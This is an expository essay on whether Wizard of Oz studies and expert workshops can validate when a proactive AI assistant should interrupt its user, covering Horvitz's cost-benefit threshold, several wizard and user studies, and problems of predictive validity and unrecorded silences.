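# Can Wizard of Oz studies and expert workshops validate when a proactive AI assistant should interrupt?

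## The decision to interrupt and what it would mean to validate it

A proactive assistant is an AI system that can offer help or act without being asked. It needs an interruption rule, written by a designer or learned from data, that determines when it should speak or act and when it should stay silent. Designers often look for this rule before the system exists, by having a hidden person play the assistant or by asking experts or future users when it should speak up. How far these methods can validate the rule depends on what validation means.

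In an experiment reported in *ArticulatePro* (Tabalba, Lee and colleagues, 2024), twelve pairs of people worked for half an hour with Arti, an assistant that listened to them talk and put up charts unprompted, and half an hour with Marti, a version without the proactive behaviour. One pair, exploring climate data for Hawaii, looked at a box plot (a chart of how values are spread) of rainfall on Kauai and quickly concluded that the island had had no rain. Arti then put up a scatter plot of rainfall and air temperature that neither of them had asked for, and it showed rain. After some confusion, the pair went back over their conclusion and realised that they had misread the first chart.

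An assistant in Arti's position could correct the mistake, ask whether the pair would like another view of the data, or stay silent and let them find it. Some participants complained that Arti broke their train of thought, which is a good reason to consider silence. But people who have not noticed a mistake will not ask for help with it. In *ProactiveVA*, Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2025) watched ten postgraduate students search a visual analysis system for public safety incidents and identified 105 problems. Nine of these were wrong conclusions that the students did not notice were wrong.

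Proactive assistants are now consumer products. Millions of programmers, for instance, use GitHub Copilot, which proposes code when they pause in their typing, as Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe in *When to Show a Suggestion?*

### Wizards, experts and users

In a Wizard of Oz study, people use what they believe is an automatic system while a hidden person, the wizard, runs all or part of it. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the name around 1980 during his dissertation work at Johns Hopkins University, and credits earlier "experimenter in the loop" studies in the same laboratory. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (Kelley, 1984) describes how he built CAL, a program that kept appointment calendars from typed English. He interviewed 23 professionals about their calendars, wrote the database functions,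 and then simulated the language processing entirely by hand to collect the sentences people typed. He used those sentences to write a first language processor. Fifteen participants used it while he stepped in whenever it failed, and he extended its dictionaries after each session. Finally, six new people used the program without a wizard, a step he called cross-validation. It responded correctly to 86 to 97 percent of their requests, depending on how strictly he counted errors.

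CAL's users started each exchange, so the wizard never had to choose when to step in. The users also knew what they had meant to type, so Kelley had a firm standard for scoring the program. Neither condition holds when researchers use the method to study interruption, as Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft did in the Lumière project on software help. And if a study stops before Kelley's last step, it doesn't show whether the finished system would do as well as the person who played it.

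An expert workshop is a structured session in which specialists propose and debate how a system should behave. One ancestor is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts through repeated anonymous questionnaires. Workshop participants instead debate openly, without anonymity. Experts are good at proposing possible behaviors for a system. In a project that Tabalba and colleagues describe, professional designers studied recordings of people's daily conversations, and one of their ideas was that a phone could open a food delivery app on hearing words such as "hungry". The designers could only guess whether the hungry person would welcome this.

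Participatory design, in which the people who will use or be affected by a system help to design it, has a more political origin. In Scandinavia in the 1970s, researchers worked with trade unions so that employees could influence the computer systems their employers were introducing. Using this approach to decide when an assistant should interrupt has the advantage of consulting the people it will interrupt. But they answer in advance, often about a situation they have to imagine, and they can be wrong about what they will tolerate when they are busy.

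Each of these methods produces elicited judgements, which are opinions about the right moment to interrupt that a study collects from a wizard, an expert or a user. A wizard usually judges live, without knowing what comes next, while workshop participants may judge after seeing the whole record.

### The threshold for acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) treated whether to interrupt as a decision under uncertainty. His example was Lookout, a program that examined each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. He trained its first classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, Lookout did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

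Leaving the option of asking aside for a moment, there are four possible outcomes.

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant acts | Wanted help | Unwanted interruption |
| Assistant stays silent | Missed moment | Welcome silence |

Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Two differences between these numbers settle the matter. Let B be the benefit of wanted help, that is, how much better it is than a missed moment. Let C be the cost of an unwanted interruption, or how much worse it is than welcome silence. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Acting is therefore better than silence when

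p × B > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and so

p > C / (C + B).

The threshold, on the right-hand side, is the harm of an unwanted interruption divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of wanted help. If the benefit is 4 and the harm is 1, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20, so the assistant should speak when it estimates a greater than 20% chance that the user wants help. If the benefit stays at 4 and the harm is 3, the threshold rises to 3/7, about 0.43. The units are arbitrary because the threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

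The threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that missing a chance to act does more harm when the user is in a rush, which lowers it. Later research supports the general point that the harm varies. In their survey *Intelligent Notification Systems*, Mehrotra and Musolesi (2017) cite experiments in which interruptions reduced speed and accuracy more on complex tasks than on simple ones, and in which people felt less disrupted when the interruption was highly relevant to what they were doing.

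The assistant can also ask the user first. Suppose that acting is worth 4 when the user wants help and −3 when not, while asking is worth 3 when the user wants help (a little less, because the user has to answer) and −1 when not. Silence is then best below a probability of 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and about 0.67, and acting is best above that. Asking may therefore suit the Kauai case, but only if an unwanted question does little harm. If an unwanted question is worth −2.5, asking is never the best choice. The users in *ProAgent* (2025), a study of a proactive assistant for daily life with 20 participants, often regarded generic questions about whether they needed help as unnecessary interruptions. They preferred something concrete, such as an arrival time or a price comparison.

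### What a verdict contains

Under the formula, the verdict "interrupt now" depends on both a guess about the user's need and a judgment of how much harm an unwanted interruption would do. Suppose two judges watching the Kauai pair both put the chance that the pair would want another chart at 30 percent, and both value wanted help at 4. One puts the harm of an unwanted chart at 1, so interrupting gains 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1, or 0.5 on average. The other puts it at 3, which gives an average loss of 0.9, so the two disagree about whether to interrupt even though they agree on how likely the pair is to want the chart.

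Agreement can mislead in the same way. A judge who sees a 50 percent chance of need and a cost of 3 will say "interrupt", and so will a judge who sees a 25 percent chance and a cost of 1. If both later see a 30 percent chance, with their costs unchanged, the second will interrupt and the first will not. Researchers who record only the verdicts will not know whether to correct the probability or the cost when the rule fails. Choosing a threshold by feel, without specifying utilities, does not solve this problem. Horvitz allowed designers and users to do so, but observed that a threshold chosen directly still implies an unstated model of costs and benefits. A wizard's decision to press a key because the moment seems right also implies such a model.

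Medicine has faced this problem for longer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) starts from Pauker and Kassirer's model of how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. The threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H the net harm of treating the healthy. This is Horvitz's threshold in another notation. The paper adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment relative to the disease. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* dates the original model to 1975 and notes that the threshold still varies with the subjective weight that individual clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits. If doctors differ on this after decades of trials, wizards and workshop members probably will too. The user's valuation should count for more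 than the expert's, because the user bears the burden of the interruption.

Guessing whether a user needs help is also hard for an outsider. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their own sessions and label what they were doing at each point, such as thinking about their code or checking a suggestion. A model predicting whether a programmer would accept a Copilot suggestion was right 61.9 percent of the time using Copilot's logs alone, and 83.6 percent of the time with the programmers' labels added. Much of what determines whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is in the programmer's head, so a wizard watching the screen can't see it either.

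Designers of current agents still use this arithmetic. *PASK* (2026) defines the goal of a proactive agent as the value of its help minus a weighted penalty for intruding, and its model can stay silent at every step. Somebody has to decide how large the weight should be. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability that the user needs help from the probability that the user would accept it. Its agent speaks when the probability of acceptance reaches C / (C + n × M), where C is the penalty for an unwanted interruption, n the probability of need and M the penalty for a missed moment. With C at 1 and M at 4, the threshold is the familiar 0.20 when need is certain and 0.33 when the chance of need is 50 percent. This adaptive threshold works only if the estimate of need is sound. One of the paper's tests used poorly calibrated estimates and a measure that combines how often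 the agent was right to speak with how many of the right moments it caught. The adaptive threshold scored 70 percent, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 81 percent.

Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues adapt the threshold to Copilot, using time as the unit. The programmer spends time waiting for a suggestion and checking it, and a good suggestion saves the difference between the time to write the code and the time to edit the suggestion. If waiting and checking take 5 seconds and a good suggestion saves 25, Copilot should not show a suggestion whose chance of acceptance is below 0.20. The researchers could not measure most of these times well enough to use them. Their best model of checking time explained only 13 percent of its variation, so they predicted acceptance alone.

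### Four claims behind the word "validated"

A team that calls its interruption rule validated may mean that the rule picks plausible times to interrupt, that judges agree on those times, that the person interrupted accepts the interruption, or that the person ends up better off than if the assistant had stayed silent. These claims need different evidence, and a rule can have evidence for one claim and against another.

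Showing that a moment is a plausible candidate for interruption takes little more than careful observation. Before they built Arti, Tabalba and colleagues had one researcher read what people had said in an earlier study and sort the openings for an assistant into six classes, including disagreement, confusion and the statement of a finding. They chose to act on findings because these were the most common, which gave them plenty of reactions to observe. That is a sensible basis for an experiment, but it doesn't show where help does the most good. Zhao and colleagues had more evidence, since they matched interaction logs with what their ten students said aloud and in interviews, and two researchers coded the material independently. They settled on long pauses as a practical signal for when their agent should step in, but their analysis still only identified moments to try.

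A further step is to check whether judges agree, as Fu and colleagues did. They scored their agent using a majority vote of three language models on whether a user needed help at a given moment and would probably accept it. They then compared these votes with the consensus of seven volunteers on 229 events. The two agreed 89.1 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the models judge much as the volunteers do. But the volunteers were annotating recorded events for a benchmark, so a badly timed offer would not have interrupted them.

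Acceptance is the user's willingness to be interrupted in this way, shown by behaviour or by report, at the time and over continued use. The most convenient sign is uptake, such as a programmer pressing the key that inserts a suggestion. Stated preference is another sign, but it can be unreliable. In the Hawaii experiment, 15 of the 24 participants preferred Marti, the assistant that did not volunteer charts. But 21 of the 24 preferred whichever assistant they had used second, including all 12 who started with Arti and nine of the 12 who started with Marti. Tabalba and colleagues suggest that Arti overwhelmed people who were still learning the system. If so, acceptance of the same interruption depends on how experienced the user is when it comes, and a single session is a poor measure of acceptance.

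To show whether interrupting leaves a person better off than staying silent, a study needs some version of silence for comparison. The Hawaii experiment had one. The pairs voiced an average of 32 discoveries per session with Arti and 16 with Marti, even though most participants preferred Marti. Arti thus seems to have been more beneficial but less accepted, though the measure of benefit has a weakness. The researchers counted any statement of a finding or decision about the data as a discovery, such as that a place lacked rainfall, whether or not it was true. The mistaken remark that Kauai had no rain would have counted. The doubled count shows that people said more about the data with Arti, and the Kauai episode shows that an unrequested chart corrected one error, but neither shows how often the pairs ended up with better answers.

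Acceptance can also overstate a suggestion's benefit. Mozannar and colleagues warn that acceptance rate stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and that a suggestion the programmer rejects may still have been useful. To test what would happen if a system picked whichever suggestion was most likely to be accepted, they took known solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible length, and used their model of acceptance to choose among the pieces. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the chosen piece lay within the first fifth of the available text in more than 60 problems, and in at least 40 it was a single token (a word or part of one). A programmer may well accept such a short suggestion but gain almost nothing from it.

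### Predictive validity

Psychologists have standard terms for checking a judgement against the outcome it is supposed to forecast. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe an investigator who gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome of interest (the criterion) for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. The investigator is studying predictive validity if the criterion is obtained some time after the test, and concurrent validity if both are obtained at about the same time.

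For interruption, the test is the judgement elicited from the wizard or workshop, and the criterion is whether a person interrupted by a working system at the moment in question accepts the interruption or ends up better off. To establish predictive validity, researchers would have to fix the judgements before running the real system, then compare them with the outcomes moment by moment. Kelley's cross-validation followed this order. He froze the program and then tried it on people who had played no part in shaping it.

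The choice of criterion matters as much as the correlation. Cronbach and Meehl caution that in some situations "the criterion is no more valid than the test". Their example is checking a drawing test for rigidity against a psychiatrist's rating of the patient. If the two agree, researchers should conclude that both reflect some common factor, without treating the psychiatrist's rating as the truth. The same applies to the comparison between language models and volunteers. Both assessed recorded events from outside, so their agreement may reflect a shared idea of what a helpful interruption looks like. A second panel of experts would be no better as a criterion for the first.

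### Silence that nobody records

A further obstacle, even in studies of working systems, is that a log of interruptions doesn't record the moments when the user would have welcomed help but the assistant didn't interrupt. Suppose an assistant interrupts ten times in an afternoon and the user welcomes eight of the interruptions, a success rate of 80 percent. If the user would have welcomed help at only two other moments, the assistant caught eight out of ten. If there were forty other moments, it caught eight out of 48, or 17 percent, but the log would be the same.

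This is an instance of the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data available for evaluating a decision system come from the system one hopes to improve. Copilot's logs, for example, record the suggestions it showed and what programmers did with them. Mozannar and colleagues used 168,807 such suggestions, shown to 535 programmers, to work out which ones a filter could have hidden. On one setting, the filter would have hidden 53 percent of them, and programmers had rejected about 91 percent of those. Mozannar and colleagues could count the other 9 percent, which programmers had accepted, only because Copilot had shown every suggestion. Once such a filter is running, programmers can't respond to the suggestions it hides. The logs also contain nothing about the moments when Copilot had nothing to offer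 but the programmer would have liked help.

Wizard studies have the same problem when researchers analyse only the moments when the wizard spoke. They can reduce it by asking users about a sample of the silent moments too, or by having the assistant sometimes speak when its rule would have kept it quiet. But users do not always know what they missed. If Arti had stayed silent, the pair might well have finished their task believing that no rain had fallen on Kauai, and they would not have known to report the missed interruption in the interview afterwards.

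## Wizard of Oz studies in which a hidden person chooses or delivers the interruption

Researchers use wizards to study interruption in two ways. In some studies, the wizard decides when to speak, so researchers can collect the wizard's judgements about good moments to interrupt. In others, researchers set the timing beforehand and have the wizard or a program carry it out, so they can compare different timings.

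A wizard who is free to choose when to speak tends to do so when the user looks stuck. If the user then does well, the help may have worked, or the user may have been about to recover anyway. Researchers who set the timing can tell these explanations apart more easily, but they do not learn when a perceptive person would have spoken. Some studies combine the two approaches, for example by fixing the style of the advice and leaving its timing to the wizard.

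### Experts watching Excel users

In the 1990s, Microsoft wanted software that could tell when someone using its spreadsheet program, Excel, needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes how the researchers studied this problem with psychologists from the company's usability laboratory. People with varying experience of Excel worked through spreadsheet tasks. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would track their actions, occasionally guess how to help, and show its advice on a second monitor.

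The advice came from experts in another room. They could see the user's screen, including mouse movements and typing, but could not hear the user and did not know which tasks the researchers had set. They typed a message when they thought they could help. The researchers wanted to learn which clues the experts relied on, and reasoned that whatever the experts found hard would also be hard to automate.

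The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but with difficulty. They were typically unsure of the user's goal and of how valuable any particular piece of help would be. Sometimes they watched in confusion for a while before the goal suddenly became clear. An expert's live judgement could change completely at that moment, even though the user's need had stayed the same.

Although the users knew that the system was experimental, they usually read its messages carefully and often took them seriously. When an expert guessed wrong, the user would often get distracted and start trying out the features that the message described. The expert, watching on a monitor, saw the user follow the advice and concluded that the guess had been right, which Horvitz and colleagues call false confirmation. The expert then sent more advice, which distracted the user further.

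When users tend to follow even misplaced advice, their compliance is weaker evidence that they needed the help. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a piece of advice fits the user's goal, and users follow fitting advice 90 percent of the time. If they follow misplaced advice only 10 percent of the time, seeing a user follow the advice should raise the expert's confidence to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86 percent. But if users trust the system enough to follow misplaced advice 60 percent of the time, the same observation should raise it only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 50 percent.

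Some Excel users acted on an expert's interruption and lost time as a result. This is a problem for any study that measures acceptance by whether users act on an interruption. If a designer collected all the moments when an expert spoke and the user complied, and then trained an assistant to speak at similar moments, the assistant would learn some of the experts' mistakes.

The experts got better at avoiding this trap with practice. They offered advice more sparingly, broke it into small steps, and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Offering advice more sparingly amounts to raising the threshold for interrupting. Conditional phrasing lowers the harm of a wrong guess, because a user who isn't trying to do x can ignore the message. An interruption rule based on the experts' first sessions would therefore differ in timing and wording from one based on their last.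 The later rule is probably better, since the experts had by then seen the effects of bad advice. But Horvitz and colleagues do not report measurements of whether users fared better as the experts grew more cautious.

The team used the studies to identify clues that a user might need help, including searching through several menus, dwelling on one object, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing a recent action, and doing something in a roundabout way. The researchers then worked with experts to build Bayesian models, which link such clues to the probability that the user needs help. Because people also pause when something unrelated distracts them, one model included distraction as a possible cause, which made a pause alone weak evidence. This work helps identify plausible moments for interruption. A descendant of the system shipped in 1997 as the Office Assistant.

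### From a wizard to a working system

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, used a wizard study to design a working assistant called SpotMe, which they then tested with users. In the wizard phase, 14 people thought aloud while exploring a public dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. A researcher, whom they believed to be an AI assistant, watched their shared screens, listened to them, decided when to step in, and sent chat messages, sometimes using drafts from the language model GPT-4o.

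One participant misread a chart as showing that 70 percent of the incidents involved Black people, and the researcher pointed out that the figure was 35 percent. Another read the words "Fatal Encounters" and said "whatever that means". The researcher offered an explanation, and the participant politely declined.

The researcher intervened 70 times, not counting exchanges that participants started, and participants took up the help in words or actions in 38 cases (54 percent). If the 70 interventions were independent, a rough 95 percent confidence interval would be 43 to 65 percent. But only 14 people received them, about five each, and someone who welcomes one message is more likely to welcome the next, so five responses from one person carry less information than one response from each of five people.

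The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number per person and r measures how alike one person's responses are. With an illustrative r of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so the 70 interventions are equivalent to about 39 independent ones and the interval widens to roughly 39 to 69 percent. It would widen further if a few people received most of the messages. Even the wider interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling users. It doesn't account for variation between wizards, and a different wizard might have chosen quite different moments.

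Khan and colleagues say they used the wizard phase to explore what people wanted from an assistant, not to evaluate whether particular interventions were appropriate or effective. They do not present the 54 percent as a success rate, and they treat uptake as a sign that people could recognise and use a kind of help, which is a weaker claim than saying the wizard did the right thing.

The researchers derived eight kinds of support from the 38 cases of uptake, such as explaining a label, correcting a misreading, and suggesting what to look at next. In the other 32 cases, the wizard often gave a familiar kind of help at a bad time, or when it should have been offered as a question or withheld. Based on these cases and the interviews, the researchers designed SpotMe to choose between staying silent, asking, and assisting directly, and let users limit how much it could intervene.

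SpotMe runs in a web browser. Every 15 seconds it sends GPT-5.4 the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. The model is instructed to consider the strength of the evidence, the expected benefit of speaking, the harm of staying silent and the harm of an unwanted intervention. Horvitz's threshold depends on the same factors, though the model weighs them in words instead of numbers.

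The researchers chose the window length and the number of screenshots by checking that the system still recognised the opportunities in the 38 cases of uptake and decided quickly enough to be useful. This check guards against missing the kinds of moments the wizard caught. It does not test whether the system stays silent when it should, because a system that flagged every moment as an opportunity would also have recognised all 38. It also could not reveal moments when the wizard overlooked a need for help.

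Sixteen people then tried SpotMe on the same dashboard in sessions of about 90 minutes. They experienced its interventions, inspected a log of its decisions, and then adjusted its settings. When asked to rate whether it generally intervened at appropriate moments, 13 of the 16 gave it 5 or more on a seven-point scale. But one participant felt pressured when SpotMe responded to a half-formed thought, another found that it responded before they had finished thinking, and a third wanted it to think further ahead.

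The log also recorded some of the moments when SpotMe had stayed silent, with its reasons, so participants could object to silences as well as interruptions. One participant accepted one silence but said of another, "Don't stay silent next time". Another thought that help at one of the silent moments would have led to an answer sooner. However, the participants identified these missed moments in hindsight, after reading what SpotMe had noticed and what it might have said.

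When choosing settings for future use, seven people allowed SpotMe to assist directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent until they called on it, and three said their choice would depend on the situation. One of the two who chose silence still wanted it to speak up if they were completely misinterpreting the data.

These results are good evidence that most participants found a working system's timing acceptable over a single session, but they don't show that the wizard's judgement predicted this. The 54 percent figure is based on responses to individual messages, while the ratings cover a whole session, so the two are not comparable. A better test would compare how often people took up each type of help in the two phases. For example, if they took up the wizard's corrections more often than its suggestions for further exploration, the test would check whether the same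 was true with SpotMe. The study also had no version of the task without an assistant, so it cannot show whether people were better off with the interruptions than without them.

### Librarians explain their timing

Wizards can also explain why they spoke when they did. For *Why and When*, Avula, Choi and Arguello (2023) recruited three reference librarians, who each helped nine of 27 pairs of students with tasks such as planning a holiday in South America. The students sat in separate rooms and communicated through Slack. They could not search the web, so they sent requests to a "searchbot", which was one of the librarians.

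The students knew that the searchbot was a person, so this was not quite a Wizard of Oz study. The researchers wanted the students to have consistent expectations, and doubted that anyone would believe a machine could give such advice unprompted.

Each pair did three 15-minute tasks. In one, the librarian could only return search results. In another, the librarian could also ask clarifying questions. In the remaining task, the librarian could also suggest how to approach it, whether or not the students had asked for anything. After each session, a researcher asked the librarian what each question and suggestion was for and why the moment had seemed right.

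The librarians gave several reasons for intervening. Some interventions felt urgent, such as when a pair seemed to be wrong about the busiest months for visiting Argentina. Others came soon after a request, when the librarian assumed that the students were paying attention to the searchbot and that it was the searchbot's turn to speak. The librarians also thought it was safe to intervene early in a task, or when the conversation slowed or went off topic.

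The students did not always experience the interventions as the librarians had intended. When the librarian could make suggestions, rather than only ask for clarification, students reported more disruption, frustration and workload, and they paid less attention to each other. Some appreciated the librarian's initiative and the extra information, while others complained of too many interruptions. With suggestions, however, pairs also considered a wider range of factors when comparing their options.

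The timing may not have caused the extra disruption, because the two conditions differed in what the librarians could say as well as when, and the students rated each task as a whole. Avula and colleagues say the links they draw between particular reasons and particular complaints are speculative. Still, the librarians' belief that early interventions do little harm seems to conflict with an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people found a searchbot disruptive when it intervened before they had understood the task.

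The librarians' explanations may not fully describe what they were thinking when they intervened. The interviewer asked for a reason each time, which encourages people to supply one. One librarian admitted to having thought less about timing and added, "It was just time to do that I guess". The interviewer asked only about interventions, so the study contains no reasons for staying silent. The researchers acknowledge that the 15-minute limit may also have made the librarians more eager to intervene than they would have been in ordinary work.

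### Wizards who watch a writer's face

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, gave their wizards much more information. They formed 15 pairs, in which one person wrote story outlines and the other secretly played the AI. The wizard could see the writer's face and screen and hear the writer think aloud. A language model drafted suggestions every ten seconds as the text changed, and the wizard could send a draft, edit it, or write something new.

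The researchers fixed the style of the suggestions and let the wizards choose when to offer them. In one 45-minute session, the wizard offered sentences that the writer could add to the story, and in the other, ideas phrased as questions. Writers felt more in control and more ownership when they received questions, but they also found the work more mentally demanding. Each writer tried both styles, in an order that varied across pairs, so this comparison is fairly sound. However, it doesn't establish when an assistant should interrupt, because it only compared styles of suggestion.

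The wizards timed their suggestions by the writer's pauses and facial expressions, such as frowns. Some waited until they understood where the story was going. One wizard said they spoke during pauses because it was hard to keep up with the writer, and a pause gave them a chance to pick the best draft. A designer might conclude from this wizard's behaviour that writers prefer suggestions during pauses, when it was the wizard who needed the pause. An assistant that can read faster might not need to wait.

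Across the two sessions, the wizards sent 486 suggestions. After a suggestion, the writers typed 1.2 times as fast as their session average, not counting suggested text they accepted. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that suggestions help writers get unstuck. But if a wizard sends a suggestion when a writer is stuck, typing is likely to speed up afterwards anyway. For example, a writer who alternates between equally long spells of 10 and 30 words a minute averages 20. If the wizard always sends a suggestion at the end of a slow spell, the writer will then type at 1.5 times the average even if they ignore it. To show a benefit, the researchers would need to compare similar pauses with and without a suggestion.

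Eight of the 15 writers said the suggestions were especially helpful when they had writer's block, which gives the claim some support. Others said the suggestions came too often or interrupted their train of thought. The researchers also report that accepting more suggestions was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy. A writer may therefore willingly accept each suggestion but still feel, by the end of the session, that the story is less their own.

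The wizards differed in how they responded to rejection. One offered fewer suggestions after several rejections and tried to infer what the writer wanted instead. Another treated the acceptance rate as a measure of satisfaction but did not adjust the suggestions in response. The number of suggestions per session also varied greatly, with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 14.2. Because each wizard worked with only one writer, we cannot tell how much of this variation came from the wizards and how much from the writers. The researchers had also asked the wizards to be active and reminded them if they sent too few suggestions, so the researchers partly determined the overall frequency. They say that what to suggest, and when, remains an open question.

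### Reading too much into a refusal

Wizards can misread rejection as well as compliance, as a smart-home study by Oh and colleagues shows. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) repeated this study and nine others with simulated people. In the original, six people each spent a few hours in a furnished apartment with what they thought was a voice assistant. Design students in a control room played the assistant, watching through cameras and typing what it would say. They were free to decide when to speak, and started or extended a conversation on their own initiative 180 times.

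One wizard kept recommending things to watch, but stopped after repeated refusals for fear of losing the user's trust. In the interview afterwards, the user said that she had been happy for the recommendations to continue, since each refusal taught the assistant more about her taste. A log of the conversation alone would have made the decision to stop look sensible. In another session, a user declined an offer to turn off the television but wanted the assistant to make the same offer again on other occasions. The first wizard stopped too soon because it misread refusals, unlike the Excel experts, who spoke too much because they misread compliance.

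The wizards in this study could have operated the lights, blinds and television directly, but they always asked permission first. The users wanted to be asked, even when the suggestion was exactly right. One was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He welcomed the offer, but did not want the assistant to change the volume without his agreement. This suggests that users who accept a question from an assistant would not necessarily accept the same action taken without asking, and that a study of one cannot stand in for a study of the other.

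About a third of the wizards' initiatives came while the user was in the middle of an activity, such as cooking or exercising, and no user reported annoyance. This may not contradict the common advice to wait for a break, because the wizards mostly offered help with the activity itself and the users had agreed to spend the time with a proactive assistant. The researchers had also told the wizards to respect the users' control over what happened, which may explain why they asked so consistently. The users gave their opinions in a joint interview with the person who had played the assistant, which may have made criticism awkward.

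### Fixing the timing in advance

Kuang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing UX Evaluation Through Collaboration with Conversational AI Assistants*, set the timing of the interruptions themselves instead of leaving it to the wizard. They studied 24 usability evaluators, whose job is to watch recordings of people using a product and note the problems those people have. While an evaluator watched a recording, an assistant pointed out possible problems. Each evaluator experienced three timings: suggestions came shortly before the problem appeared in the video, at the same time, or shortly after.

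ChatGPT had written the suggestions in advance from transcripts of the recordings, and the hidden person only answered the evaluators' questions. As a check on the quality of the suggestions, three usability experts independently analysed the same recordings and agreed on a list of 17 problems. Twelve of ChatGPT's 14 suggestions matched problems on that list.

The timing made no significant difference to how many problems the evaluators found, but most preferred suggestions that came after the problem and rated the assistant as more trustworthy and efficient when it used this timing. The researchers had expected that some evaluators might like to judge a segment themselves first, because people in an earlier study had worried that simultaneous suggestions would bias them. Because the same people tried all three timings with suggestions from the same source, this is better evidence about the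 effect of timing than a wizard's free choices can provide.

The result supports a fairly narrow claim about acceptance. The evaluators accepted 77.6 percent of the suggestions, but accepting one meant agreeing that it described a real usability problem, so an evaluator could accept a suggestion and still wish it had come later. The study compared three ways of interrupting but had no condition without suggestions, so it cannot show that any of them was better than not interrupting.

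It is also unclear how far the preference for later suggestions extends beyond recordings. The researchers knew where each problem occurred because ChatGPT had processed the whole transcript beforehand. During live work, an assistant cannot predict a problem with the same certainty, and by the time it can reliably detect one, the person may have moved on. Also, "after the problem" specifies a point in the video but not what the evaluator was doing then, such as writing a note or thinking about something seen earlier.

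A fixed timing therefore needs a trigger that the eventual system can detect, such as "ten seconds after the user stops typing". A trigger like "when the user becomes confused" requires someone to judge whether the user is confused. If the wizard makes that judgement, the study again depends on the wizard's perception, however strict the rest of the script is.

### Objections to wizards and possible replies

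A common objection is that a wizard understands more than the eventual system will. A person can easily combine a frown, a sigh and a half-finished sentence, and users may accept interruptions from such a perceptive assistant that they would not accept from a clumsier one. Researchers can reduce this problem by limiting the wizard's information. The Excel experts had only the screen, and the librarians left the room before the students heard the details of their task. Khan and colleagues matched their wizard and their system reasonably well, since both used the screen, speech and the user's actions. The story-writing wizards, however, watched the writer's face, which a writing assistant without a camera could not do.

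A wizard who sees only what the system would see can still understand it better than the system does. This objection is weaker than it used to be. In 2023 Avula and colleagues considered unprompted advice about how to approach a task far beyond commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa, but three years later SpotMe was suggesting unexplored parts of a dashboard to its users. The difference in understanding now depends on the task and the model, and researchers can measure it by giving the wizard and the system the same recordings.

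A wizard also needs time to notice something, decide to speak, and type or choose a message. In the story-writing study, suggestions often arrived after the writer had moved on to the next sentence. One writer said that by then it was too late to change the plot. The wizard, the language model, and writers who put off looking at the sidebar all contributed to the delay. A rejection in such a study may mean that the wizard chose a bad moment, or chose a good one but missed it.

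A working system also has delays. SpotMe checked for opportunities every 15 seconds and took 13.2 seconds on average to decide, so if something happened just after one check, the user might wait about 28 seconds for a response. Researchers can speed up a wizard with prepared messages or add an artificial delay to match the system. Either way, they should record both when the wizard decided to speak and when the message appeared, so that they can distinguish bad judgement from slow delivery.

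Wizards also differ from one another and change over time. The Excel experts grew more cautious, the story-writing wizards disagreed about how to treat rejections, and two people who operated the same robot in another experiment differed in caution. Using several wizards, each with several users, makes it possible to check whether a finding depends on one person. The librarian study did this well, because each of the three librarians worked through all nine combinations of task order and condition order.

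Even so, none of these studies reports how often two wizards would have chosen the same moment, so they offer little support for the claim that judges agree. A second wizard could silently watch the same session and press a key whenever they would have spoken, and the researchers could then compare the two records. The comparison would be most reliable up to the first intervention, because after that the second wizard would be watching a user whose behaviour the first wizard had already changed.

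The most thorough way to reduce variation between wizards is to give them all a script that specifies what to say and under what conditions. The more closely they follow it, the more the study tests the researchers' rule rather than the wizards' own judgement. This helps a team that already has a rule. A team still looking for one might first let wizards choose freely, write down the rule that seems to explain their choices, and then have new wizards apply it to new users.

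The deception can also affect the results, because people may respond differently to a machine than to a person. In the smart-home study, one user found a suggestion useful but ignored it because he felt no need to answer a machine. He might have felt obliged to answer a person. The students in the librarian study knew that a person was addressing them, so ignoring a suggestion may have taken more effort or caused more embarrassment than ignoring software would have. Their complaints about disruption may therefore overstate how disruptive the same messages would be from an automatic assistant.

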